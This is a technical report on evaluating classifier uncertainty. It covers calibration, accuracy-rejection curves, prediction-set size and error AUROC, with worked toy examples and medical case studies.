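# Evaluating predictive uncertainty with rejection-accuracy curves, area over the ROC curve and prediction-set size at high coverage

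## What a test of predictive uncertainty measures

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a tissue sample, or one of a thousand object names for a photograph. Most classifiers also produce numbers from which one can work out how uncertain each label is, which researchers call predictive uncertainty. It matters because an ordinary classifier labels every input, including those on which it does little better than guess, and in medicine or engineering a wrong label can do serious harm. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can decline to give a label. These models compute a confidence score for each prediction and, when the score is too low, leave the case to a human expert. Researchers were already studying the idea in 1970.

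The arrangement works only if low-confidence predictions are wrong more often than the others. Otherwise, the expert receives a random sample of cases and most errors go through unreviewed. So the confidence score has to be tested, which is harder than testing the labels.

A test set is a collection of inputs with known true labels. It shows whether each prediction was right, but not how unsure the classifier should have been. In *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025) use the probability that the predicted label is wrong for the given input as one natural standard, and point out that nobody can observe this probability in real data. Suppose a classifier mislabels 30% of scans that have a certain kind of blur. The test set may hold only one such scan, and the 30% error rate can't be determined from a single right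 or wrong prediction.

Researchers therefore test the score against something they can check, nearly always whether the output is correct. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli et al., 2026) surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in large language models, and 146 of them used correctness as the target.

Judging an uncertainty score by whether predictions are correct can make the score look worse than it is. A classifier that guesses between two equally likely labels is right half the time, and each correct guess counts against the score even though the score was rightly high. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, report that a classifier sometimes chose the right label on very noisy electrocardiograms even though it should have been uncertain, so the test understated how well the uncertainty score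 worked. For the same reason, a single prediction can't show whether a score works. The test has to use many predictions and check whether errors are more common among those with high scores than among those with low scores.

Correctness also treats all errors alike, whatever their cause. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity (the classes overlap, or the model's form prevents it from separating them) from novelty (the input resembles nothing in the training data). Test sets usually come from the same source as the training data and so contain few novel inputs. A good result on such a test set is therefore weak evidence about how the uncertainty score behaves on novel inputs.

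### Uncertainty scores

An uncertainty score is a number attached to each prediction, higher when the model is less sure. A confidence score is the same thing with the sign reversed. Most neural-network classifiers end in a step called softmax, which turns their raw outputs into one probability per class, with the probabilities adding up to one. The simplest uncertainty score is whatever the winning class leaves over:

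u(x) = 1 − max p_k(x)

where p_k(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k for the input x, and the maximum runs over all classes. de Jong and colleagues use the example of an epilepsy classifier, which is less certain when it gives the diagnosis with probability 0.55 than when it gives it with probability 0.97. The uncertainty scores are 0.45 and 0.03.

The other common choice is the entropy of the class probabilities:

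H(x) = −Σ p_k(x) log p_k(x)

with the sum over all classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum when every class has the same share. For the two epilepsy diagnoses it comes to 0.69 and 0.13 (with natural logarithms). When there are only two classes, one probability fixes the other, so entropy and the simpler score always put predictions in the same order. With three or more classes they can disagree, as these two invented predictions do:

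| Photograph | cat | dog | fox | One minus largest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Q | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

P is less certain than Q by the simpler score, but more certain by entropy. Both rankings are reasonable descriptions, because P splits its probability almost evenly between two labels, while Q has a clearer favourite but spreads the rest more widely. We need test data to find out which score is the better guide to errors.

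An uncertainty score can come from the disagreement among several trained copies of a network or from a separate model, as well as from one network's class probabilities. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, note that any real-valued score can rank predictions, but calibration makes sense only for a confidence score between 0 and 1.

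### Ranking and calibration

We can test how well an uncertainty score ranks predictions by sorting them from most to least certain and checking whether the errors fall near the end. Accuracy-rejection curves and the area over the ROC curve depend on the score only through this order. An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy as the least certain predictions are removed. The area over the ROC curve is the share of pairs, each with one wrong and one right prediction, in which the score rates the wrong one as more certain.

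Calibration is a demand on the numbers themselves. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence (Galil and colleagues use 15 bins), takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

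ECE = Σ (n_j / N) × |accuracy_j − mean confidence_j|

where n_j is the number of predictions in bin j and N is the total.

Galil and colleagues use two imaginary stock-market models to show that a model can be well calibrated and still rank its predictions badly, or the reverse. Each model predicts whether a share will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns confidence 0.95 to every prediction. Its calibration error is therefore zero, but because its scores are all the same, they can't help identify the 5% of predictions that are wrong. Model B is right only 40% of the time, with confidence 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.4 × |1 − 0.6| + 0.6 × |0 − 0.4| = 0.40, which is very high, yet an investor who ignores every prediction with confidence 0.4 never acts on a wrong one. Model A provides more than twice as many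 usable predictions, each with a 5% risk of being wrong, so the choice between them depends on how much risk the investor can tolerate.

The two properties can differ because applying a strictly increasing function to every score can change the scores but not their order. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) explains that each comparison between a right and a wrong prediction therefore comes out the same, so any average over such comparisons is unchanged.

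Calibration, by contrast, can change even when the ranking does not. Suppose a classifier makes 300 predictions, 100 each at confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and gets 90, 80 and 60 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated. Squaring every confidence gives 0.81, 0.64 and 0.36, which preserves the ranking but creates gaps of 9, 16 and 24 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The calibration error rises from zero to about 0.16.

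The word "strictly" matters because some popular methods for fixing bad calibration use functions with flat stretches. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a rising step function to the relation between confidence and accuracy. Predictions on the same step become ties, and the usual pairwise measure counts a tie as half a success, so the ranking result changes. *Beyond ECE* (2026) describes the change as typically small. But in tests on long answers from language models, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that binned calibration, which gives all scores in a bin the same value, consistently achieved the lowest calibration error and made the ranking worse.

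Temperature scaling, a less obvious case, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. When Pignet and colleagues applied it to a two-class problem with a range of values of T, the calibration error changed but the ranking did not. With two classes, the ranking stays the same because the larger probability equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two raw outputs, and this rises with d at any temperature. Galil and colleagues applied temperature scaling to classifiers for ImageNet, an image collection with a thousand classes, and found that it did change the ranking, mostly for the better.

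The two results are compatible because temperature scaling is an increasing transformation of the confidence score only when there are two classes. With more classes, the largest probability after scaling also depends on how the remaining probability was spread among the other classes, so the old score alone doesn't determine the new one. For photographs P and Q, scaling with T = 2 changes the largest probabilities from 0.50 and 0.55 to 0.47 and 0.44, which reverses their order.

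A low calibration error does not guarantee good ranking. Model A is calibrated but does not rank its inputs at all, and Liang and colleagues make the same point about any constant score equal to the overall accuracy. Pignet and colleagues ran an experiment on synthetic data, where they knew the true probability of error for every input, and found almost no correlation (0.0009) between calibration error and how well the scores ordered the inputs by that probability. They call calibration a much stronger requirement than correct ranking, which is right in one sense, because calibration ties the score to particular values, while infinitely many scores share any given ranking.

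Among real classifiers, ranking quality and calibration are only loosely related, and the relation varies with model design, so one can't safely be inferred from the other. Across their 523 ImageNet models, Galil and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.44 between ranking quality and calibration error, which means that models with better ranking tended to have lower calibration error. The correlation was −0.74 for 33 models of the ResNet family but +0.76 for 28 models of the XCiT family, where models with better ranking tended to have worse calibration.

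Whether to measure calibration or ranking depends on the use. A clinician who reads "probability 0.9" on a screen needs calibration, for which de Jong and colleagues recommend ECE, while a system that passes its least certain cases to the clinician needs ranking. Ranking is also the fairer test when the score was never a probability. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it for that reason, since the numerical confidence that language models report is often inaccurate, and agreement among a handful of sampled answers yields only a few coarse values. Liang and colleagues found 146 language-model papers that tested against correctness, of which 81 reported only ranking measures. The results in those 81 papers can show which answers to check first, but not how often an answer with a given score is wrong.

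### Prediction sets and the two meanings of "coverage"

A classifier can also express uncertainty by returning several labels, called a prediction set. A separate question is how many labels the set must contain to include the true one 95% or 99% of the time. Conformal prediction, which sets the cut-off for the list on held-out labelled data, can deliver the chosen percentage with almost any score. Reaching that percentage is not enough by itself, because a set of every possible label always includes the true one. According to de Jong and colleagues, a poor score still reaches the target, but its sets may always be long. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) accordingly treats set size as the standard measure of how informative a set is. Comparing methods by set size is fair only when their sets contain the true label equally often.

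Set size depends on how highly the classifier placed the true label, which the other tests do not measure. Ranking and calibration, as described above, concern only the label the classifier chose. When that label is wrong, their results are the same whether the true label came second or nine-hundredth. A prediction set, however, must extend far enough down the classifier's list to include the true label.

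The literature calls the percentage "coverage", but also uses that word for something else. In work on prediction sets, coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. The usual guarantee holds on average over all test inputs, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains; coverage can be far lower on a chosen subgroup. In work on classifiers that may decline to answer, coverage is the share of inputs that receive an answer. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) combines the two techniques, and its introduction uses both senses within a few paragraphs, first in a "coverage guarantee" for the sets and then for the "fraction of predictions made". The review by de Jong and colleagues also uses both.

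"95% coverage" may mean that the classifier answered 95 of every 100 inputs, with any number of mistakes among them, or that it gave a list of labels for all 100 and the true label was on 95 of the lists. Raising coverage in the first sense leads to more errors among the answers, while raising it in the second sense makes the lists longer. In this report, coverage means the probability that a prediction set contains the true label. The rejection rate is the share of predictions withheld because their uncertainty scores are highest, and the acceptance rate is one minus the rejection rate.

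### Ten predictions

The measurements are easier to compare on a small invented data set. A classifier makes ten predictions, which we sort by uncertainty score from most certain (position 1) to least certain (position 10). Three are wrong, so the accuracy is 70%.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

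The table gives no probabilities, but evaluating the ranking doesn't require them. Position can serve as the uncertainty score, since any other score with the same order would give the same results. A perfect ranking would put the three errors at positions 8, 9 and 10. Here two are near the end, but the third is at position 4, among the predictions a user would be most inclined to trust. Later sections compute each metric on these ten predictions, adding details where a metric requires more than the order.

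## Tumour classifiers that may decline to answer

Hanczar and Dougherty (2008), in *Classification with reject option in gene expression data*, argued that a tumour classifier should be able to decline some cases, as a doctor can refer a patient with ambiguous symptoms to a specialist. A classifier that gets the cancer type wrong for 20% of patients may be useless for choosing a treatment. Doctors might prefer one that answers for only some patients, provided it is almost always right about those. The accuracy-rejection curve shows how much accuracy such a classifier gains by declining more cases.

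### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow proposed a rule for declining cases in a 1957 paper on character recognition, and analysed the resulting trade-off in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The classifier computes a probability for every class and rejects the input x when even the largest of them is below a threshold t:

reject x if max P(k | x) < t

If the probabilities are exactly right, the largest one is the chance that the predicted label is correct. When the classifier has to answer m cases out of a batch, its expected number of errors is the sum of 1 − max P(k | x) over the cases it answers. Chow's rule is optimal in the sense that it minimises this sum by answering the m cases with the largest max P(k | x).

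The threshold depends on the losses assigned to errors and referrals. If a wrong label has loss C_e, a referral has loss C_r and a right label has none, the expected loss from answering is (1 − max P(k | x)) × C_e. Referral has the lower expected loss when the largest probability is below 1 − C_r / C_e. If the loss from a wrong label is ten times the loss from a referral, the threshold is 0.9.

All this assumes exact probabilities, but real classifiers only estimate them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed how errors in these estimates make the rule fail. For example, a classifier might be overconfident when it calls tumours benign and underconfident when it calls them malignant. Of the tumours it calls benign with probability 0.9, only 80% are benign, while of those it calls malignant with probability 0.8, 95% are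 malignant. A threshold of 0.85 would accept these benign predictions and reject the malignant ones, even though the malignant ones are more often correct.

Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each class. On pixels from remote-sensing images of English farmland, their rule was more accurate than Chow's single-threshold rule at the same rejection rates. However, they tuned the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Their rule is identical to Chow's when all the thresholds are equal, so it could hardly have been less accurate on those pixels. Their criticism of the single threshold doesn't depend on that experiment.

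### Drawing the curve

Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) named the accuracy-rejection curve in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, but the plot is older. Fumera and colleagues used one and credited it to a 1994 paper by Battiti and Colla. To draw the curve, one rejects a growing share of the test predictions, the most uncertain first, and recomputes accuracy on the rest each time.

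For the ten predictions of the previous section, where positions 4, 8 and 10 are wrong, rejection starts at position 10 and works backwards:

| Predictions rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right among accepted | 7 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
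| Accuracy, oracle ranking | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average accuracy, random rejection | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rejecting a wrong prediction raises accuracy among the accepted predictions, while rejecting a correct one lowers it if any errors remain. Accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.75 because the classifier rejects correct predictions but keeps the confident error at position 4, which becomes a larger share of the accepted predictions.

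With thousands of test predictions, each step rejects a group of them, and the curve falls only where that group is more accurate than the predictions still accepted. With Chow's exact probabilities, this would happen only by chance, because no rejected case is more likely to be right than an accepted one. A long fall on a large test set is therefore a sign that the score ranks predictions badly in that range.

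Random rejection leaves a random sample of the predictions, so accuracy stays at 0.70 on average, though it varies between individual random orders. The further a score's curve lies above this flat line, the more informative the score is. An oracle ranking rejects every wrong prediction before any right one. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) describes this as the ideal and notes that thresholds usually can't achieve it. A classifier with error rate e and an oracle ranking has accuracy (1 − e) / (1 − r) at rejection rate r, until it reaches 1.00 at r = e. In the table, this happens after three of the ten predictions are rejected.

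The height of a curve therefore depends on both how often the classifier is right and how well its scores rank its errors. The distinction may not matter to a hospital choosing between complete systems, but it matters to a researcher comparing uncertainty scores, who should compare them on the same predicted labels.

### Does the best classifier stay the best?

The classifier with the highest accuracy on all cases is not necessarily the best once rejection is allowed. Nadeem and colleagues wanted to test the common assumption that it is. A second classifier might get only six of ten predictions right but have an oracle ranking. Its accuracies after zero to four rejections would be 0.60, 0.67, 0.75, 0.86 and 1.00, against 0.70, 0.78, 0.75, 0.86 and 0.83 for the classifier in the table. It would be 10 percentage points less accurate before any rejections but 17 points more accurate after four.

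The study's subject was gene-expression data from microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. Nadeem and colleagues compared five types of classifier:

- linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, which model each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points and separate the clouds with a straight or a curved boundary;
- support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, in a linear version and a "radial" version that allows curved boundaries;
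- random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees.

Microarray studies often have fewer than a hundred patients, too few to measure accuracy well, so Nadeem and colleagues used artificial data for most of their experiments. Each artificial sample had 400 features, 20 informative about the class and 380 noise. They selected 20 features with a statistical test, trained the classifiers on 50, 100 or 200 samples, and then ran them on 10,000 test samples. They raised the rejection rate from 0% to 100% in 500 steps, repeated the whole process 100 times and averaged the curves.

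In one of these experiments, with 50 training samples and classes that a straight boundary could separate, the radial support vector machine was about 87% accurate without rejection and the random forest 85%. At a rejection rate of 50%, the random forest was more accurate. In the same experiment, linear discriminant analysis and the linear support vector machine were almost equally accurate without rejection. The linear support vector machine was more accurate at rejection rates between about 3% and 45%, and discriminant analysis was more accurate at higher rates.

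Nadeem and colleagues classified the relations between curves as crossing, diverging (together at first, then apart) or evenly spaced. Of 90 experiments, 43 had crossing curves, 64 had diverging curves and 22 had evenly spaced ones. These counts add up to more than 90 because each experiment compared five classifiers, which make ten pairs, and different pairs can fall into different types. At least one pair crossed in 43 experiments, but the share of all pairs that crossed may be much smaller. The classification also relies on visual judgement, since the definitions set no numerical limit on, for example, how even the spacing must be.

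Crossings were less common when the artificial data were modelled on real cancer data. In 72 experiments the researchers chose the statistical properties of the data themselves, and crossings appeared in 40. In the other 18 they estimated those properties from real cancer data. Two of these have no reported result, and among the remaining 16, crossings appeared in 3 and evenly spaced curves in 10. On data modelled on patients, the ranking of classifiers without rejection was therefore usually a fair guide to their ranking with it. The assumption that the two rankings match is still false as a general rule, because a single clear crossing on 10,000 test samples is enough to refute it.

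Nadeem and colleagues also used three sets of real patient data:

| Data set | Samples | Relations between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 39 with cancer, 23 without | Several crossings |
| Lymphoid cancer | 58 with cancer, 19 without | Four crossings, one diverging pair |
| Breast cancer | 115 with good prognosis, 180 with poor | Mostly diverging, one evenly spaced pair, no crossing reported |

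Here they had no separate test set and used 10-fold cross-validation. They divided the patients into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They did the whole procedure ten times with different divisions and averaged the 100 curves. Averaging reduces the variation due to how the patients were divided, but not the variation due to which patients were in the study, because every repetition uses the same patients. The crossings came from the two small data sets, and some may be due to chance.

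### Reading a curve

One can use accuracy-rejection curves to choose a classifier in two ways. If the application requires a certain accuracy, one picks the classifier whose curve reaches it with the fewest rejections. If experts can review only a certain share of cases, one picks the classifier whose curve is highest when that share is rejected.

On the ten predictions, reaching an accuracy of 0.85 requires rejecting three, and reaching 0.90 requires rejecting seven. Accuracy is 0.78 after one rejection and 0.75 after two, so a reviewer with time for two cases should be given only one. With so few predictions, the advantage of rejecting one rather than two is due to chance, and a cut-off chosen because it looks best on the test data will tend to do worse on new patients. Hanczar and Dougherty guarded against this by using half the training samples to build the classifier and the other half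 to set its thresholds.

Their results also show that reaching a low error rate can require rejecting most samples. On artificial data modelled on colon cancer, a linear support vector machine had an error rate of 15% without rejection. To bring the selective error (the error rate among accepted predictions) down to 5%, it had to reject 91% of the samples. Even with a target of 15%, it rejected 12%, because setting the thresholds had used half of the training data and left a weaker classifier.

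The right-hand end of a curve is unreliable because few predictions remain there. If m predictions remain and their true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about √(a(1 − a) / m). For a true accuracy of 0.9, that is one percentage point with 1,000 predictions left, three points with 100 and more than nine with 10. In the colon cancer data, rejecting 90% of the 62 samples leaves about six, and a single error among them changes accuracy by 17 points. At a rejection rate of 100%, no predictions remain, and Nadeem and colleagues set accuracy to 100% by convention. If the most certain of the ten predictions were wrong, the curve would drop to zero after nine rejections and jump to 100% at the tenth.

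Few applications operate at high rejection rates. Fumera and colleagues regarded rejection rates from 0% to 20% as usually the most relevant, because handling many rejected cases takes too long. If two classifiers' curves cross at a rejection rate of 45%, the crossing is therefore irrelevant for most purposes.

Some systems don't allow a full curve. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that certain models have no setting for the rejection rate, and that a model that learns to classify and reject at the same time may need retraining for every point on the curve.

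### When one class is rare

Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, and it can be high even when a classifier has learned very little. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) uses data on 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 102 benign and 45 malignant. A classifier that called every tumour benign would be right for 69% of these patients but would miss every cancer.

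Rejection can make this worse, because a classifier is often most certain about the common class. The following invented figures are for 100 tumours, 20 of them malignant, before and after a classifier rejects its 40 least certain predictions:

| | All 100 accepted | 60 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, labelled malignant | 16 | 2 |
| Malignant, labelled benign | 4 | 3 |
| Benign, labelled malignant | 8 | 2 |
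| Benign, labelled benign | 72 | 53 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 92% |
| Precision | 67% | 50% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |

Precision is the share of "malignant" labels that are correct. Recall is the share of malignant tumours that the classifier labels malignant. Precision-reject and recall-reject curves plot these quantities, instead of accuracy, for the accepted predictions.

Although recall has fallen, the classifier misses three cancers instead of four, and 15 of the 20 malignant tumours are now with a doctor. But the rejections have improved safety very little. A patient whose tumour the classifier calls benign has a 5% chance of having cancer both before the rejections (4 of 76) and after them (3 of 56), and the accuracy curve doesn't show this.

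Fischer and Wollstadt found this pattern in the adrenal data, where accuracy rose at high rejection rates while precision and recall declined. They conclude that accuracy-rejection curves are unsuitable for imbalanced data. Their own results suggest this conclusion is a little too strong, because the accuracy and precision curves had similar shapes when the classifier accepted at least 80% of cases, the range they consider important in practice. The recall curve differed even in that range, however, which matters a great deal when the rare class is cancer.

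Balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for each class, is another remedy. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) plots it against the share of patients retained. Balanced accuracy was 0.86 (95% interval 0.83 to 0.88) when the most uncertain 20% of patients were excluded. Among those excluded, it was 0.51, about what guessing would achieve in a two-class problem.

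### The curve in recent studies

Rejection has become a standard test of uncertainty scores in medicine. In de Jong and colleagues' review of biosignal research, 34% of the papers used uncertainty to reject difficult samples, some with only one threshold. The reviewers advise against using a single threshold because the right balance between accuracy and rejection is rarely known in advance and models are hard to compare at only one point.

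*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* reports a classifier that got 966 of 1,000 brain scans right. A rejection rule withheld 18 predictions, 12 of them wrong, which raised accuracy from 96.6% to 97.8%. Random rejection would have caught fewer than one error on average, so the rule works well on the predictions it withholds. An oracle that rejected 18 wrong predictions would have reached 98.4%. The rule still accepted 22 wrong predictions, and one cut-off isn't enough to tell whether rejecting another 50 scans would catch most of them or hardly any.

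Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, evaluated classifiers across the whole range of rejection rates. They trained two image classifiers on 917 pictures of single cervical cells and compared the better one with an ensemble that averages the probabilities from both. They detected no significant difference in accuracy, but the single classifier could accept only its most confident 18.3% of predictions before making an error, while the ensemble could accept 72.8%.

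That contrast is striking but fragile, because it depends entirely on each system's most confident error. For the ten predictions, the error-free share is 30%, but it would be 70% if the prediction at position 4 had been right. The area under the curve of error against acceptance rate is more robust evidence, and it was lower for the ensemble in all five test folds. But the ensemble produced more false negatives (14 against 10), so a laboratory that cares most about missed abnormal cells would want to see the recall-reject curve before choosing it.

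Researchers also use these curves to evaluate scores for particular kinds of uncertainty, such as that due to noise in the data or to the model's lack of knowledge, but the curves are poorly suited to telling these kinds apart. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) proves that ordering predictions by total uncertainty, which combines both kinds, minimises the expected error averaged over rejection rates. A score that perfectly measured only the model's lack of knowledge could therefore have a mediocre curve. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) drew curves for total uncertainty and for each kind in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, and found that the results were highly correlated. They call the curves a coarse visual check that does not allow rigorous statistical comparison.

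Visual inspection also becomes impractical with many data sets. Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification*, used 99 data sets and replaced each curve with a rank correlation between uncertainty and error. For single decision trees, the correlation was negative on 29% of the data sets, so wrong predictions tended to have lower uncertainty scores than right ones. With their own method, which classifies an input by comparing it with every training example, the share fell to 5%. Rejecting the predictions that the single trees rated least certain would often have reduced accuracy, whereas Nadeem and colleagues found that accuracy increased with the rejection rate in all their results.

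## Checking the error ranking against human disagreement

To assess an uncertainty score's ranking separately from the classifier's accuracy, researchers usually count how often a wrong prediction has a higher score than a right one. Pignet and colleagues asked whether this count, which uses only right-or-wrong labels, is a fair test of the ranking. They proved that ranking predictions by their true probability of error gets the best possible result. They then checked whether better rankings get better results in practice, using disagreement among human annotators in place of the true probabilities.

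### The ROC curve for errors

The count comes from the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, traces it to signal detection theory, which deals with telling a signal from random noise. Here the thing to detect is a wrong prediction, and the uncertainty score is the detector. One chooses a threshold, flags every prediction whose score is above it, and computes two rates:

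true positive rate = wrong predictions flagged / all wrong predictions

false positive rate = right predictions flagged / all right predictions

The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second as the threshold falls from a level that flags nothing to one that flags everything. A "positive" here is a wrong prediction, so a cancer the classifier diagnoses correctly counts as a negative.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, helped to make this a standard test for neural networks. They used the largest softmax probability as the confidence score and reported the area under the ROC curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for a random one. Their results for three image collections were:

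| Images | Error rate | Area under the ROC curve | Mean confidence of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| A hundred kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

Most of the misread digits had high confidence scores. The scores still ranked the errors well, because correct predictions usually had even higher scores.

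On the ten predictions introduced earlier, three are wrong (positions 4, 8 and 10) and seven are right. Lowering the threshold flags position 10 first:

| Positions flagged | none | 10 | 9–10 | 8–10 | 5–10 | 4–10 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 1 |

The curve rises in steps, with height 1/3 over a width of 1/7, height 2/3 over the next 3/7, and height 1 over the remaining 3/7. The area under it is 1/21 + 6/21 + 9/21 = 16/21, or 0.762.

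### Counting misordered pairs

The denominator is 21 because three wrong and seven right predictions make 21 pairs. Each step to the right on the staircase flags one right prediction, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of wrong predictions that the threshold has already flagged, which are those with higher uncertainty scores. Adding up the steps therefore counts the pairs in which the wrong prediction has the higher score. The area under the curve, called the error AUROC, is the probability that this happens for a random pair:

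error AUROC = P(u_wrong > u_right) + ½ P(u_wrong = u_right)

where u_wrong and u_right are the uncertainty scores of a random wrong and a random right prediction. The area over the curve is one minus this, the share of pairs in the wrong order. The error at position 4 is in the wrong order with the right predictions at 5, 6, 7 and 9, and the error at position 8 with the one at 9. That makes 5 misordered pairs out of 21, and an area over the curve of 0.238.

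A version of a shortcut that Flach describes gives the same result without listing the pairs. The positions of the wrong predictions add up to 22 (4 + 8 + 10). Subtracting the smallest sum that three positions can have (1 + 2 + 3 = 6) and dividing by the number of pairs gives (22 − 6)/21 = 16/21.

The rule for ties matters when a score takes only a few values. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) counts only pairs in which the failed answer has a strictly higher score, so a tie counts as 0 and a constant score would get 0. The definition by Pignet and colleagues uses "less than or equal", which, read literally, would give the same useless score a 1. Counting a tie as one half gives it 0.5, which is the area under its diagonal ROC curve.

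Papers usually report the area under the ROC curve. In *Robust Reductions from Ranking to Classification*, Balcan, Bansal and colleagues instead use the area over it as a loss to minimise. The two measures are equivalent, but differences between good scores are easier to see in the area over the curve. Raising error AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99, for example, halves the number of misordered pairs, though the change looks negligible.

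A score can be informative even when its error AUROC is near 0.5. Flach points out that this value can arise when half of one class gets the highest scores and the other half the lowest. Suppose a classifier makes 20 predictions and gets only its two least certain and two most certain ones wrong. Half the pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction are misordered, so the AUROC is 0.5, but rejecting the two least certain predictions would remove half the errors.

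### The number of errors cancels out

Because the metric is a share of pairs, it doesn't depend on how many errors the classifier makes. If we replace each of the seven correct predictions in the example with ten correct ones that have nearly the same uncertainty score, we get 73 predictions, and the error rate falls from 30% to 4%. Of the 210 pairs, 50 are misordered, so the area over the curve is still 0.238.

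The two classifiers have the same error AUROC but would be very different to work with. Catching two of the three errors means rejecting three predictions from the original ten, and two of those three are wrong. In the larger set, it means rejecting twelve predictions, ten of which are right, so a reviewer would spend most of the time confirming correct labels.

Hendrycks and Gimpel knew of this problem and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong and recall is the true positive rate. This area was 48% for the digits and 62% for CIFAR-100, which reverses the order of the two collections. Errors among the digits were so rare that, even with a good ranking, many of the flagged predictions were correct.

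Error AUROC's insensitivity to class imbalance is useful for other purposes, such as comparing models that make different numbers of mistakes. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) chose the metric partly for this reason in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They tested detectors that read the internal activations of 18 language models to identify wrong tool calls (instructions from the model to another program). Among the nine models with about 8 billion parameters, tool-call accuracy explained almost none of the variation in error AUROC (R² = 0.005).

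Error AUROC can depend on accuracy in practice, even though the number of errors cancels out of the formula, because a more accurate classifier also makes different errors, which may be easier or harder to detect. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, error AUROC fell as the error rate rose. Comparing models with different accuracies therefore requires more than this one metric.

### The ranking that gets the highest error AUROC

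Write φ(x) for the true probability that the classifier's label for input x is wrong:

φ(x) = P(Y ≠ ŷ(x) | X = x)

where ŷ(x) is the predicted label and Y the true one. Pignet and colleagues prove that a score attains the highest possible error AUROC exactly when it ranks inputs in the same order as φ. The score needn't equal φ, because only the order matters. What makes the theorem useful is that nobody has to know φ to compute the error AUROC.

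To see why, suppose the classifier is wrong on one input with probability 0.3 and on a second with probability 0.1, independently. The pair counts only if exactly one prediction is wrong. The first alone is wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the second alone with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Ranking the first input as less certain is therefore correct more often than the reverse order, by 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.20. For any error probabilities a and b, this gap equals the difference between them, because a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b.

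Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, derived the general formula on which the theorem rests. Applied to errors, it says that a score falls short of the best possible error AUROC by

E[ |φ(X) − φ(X′)| × 1(the score misorders X and X′) ] / (2e(1 − e))

where X and X′ are two random inputs, e is the overall error rate, and the indicator 1(…) is one when the score and φ put the two inputs in opposite orders and zero otherwise. No term can be negative, so the shortfall is zero only if the score misorders no pairs with different error probabilities (apart from a set of pairs with probability zero). Inputs with exactly the same φ can come in any order.

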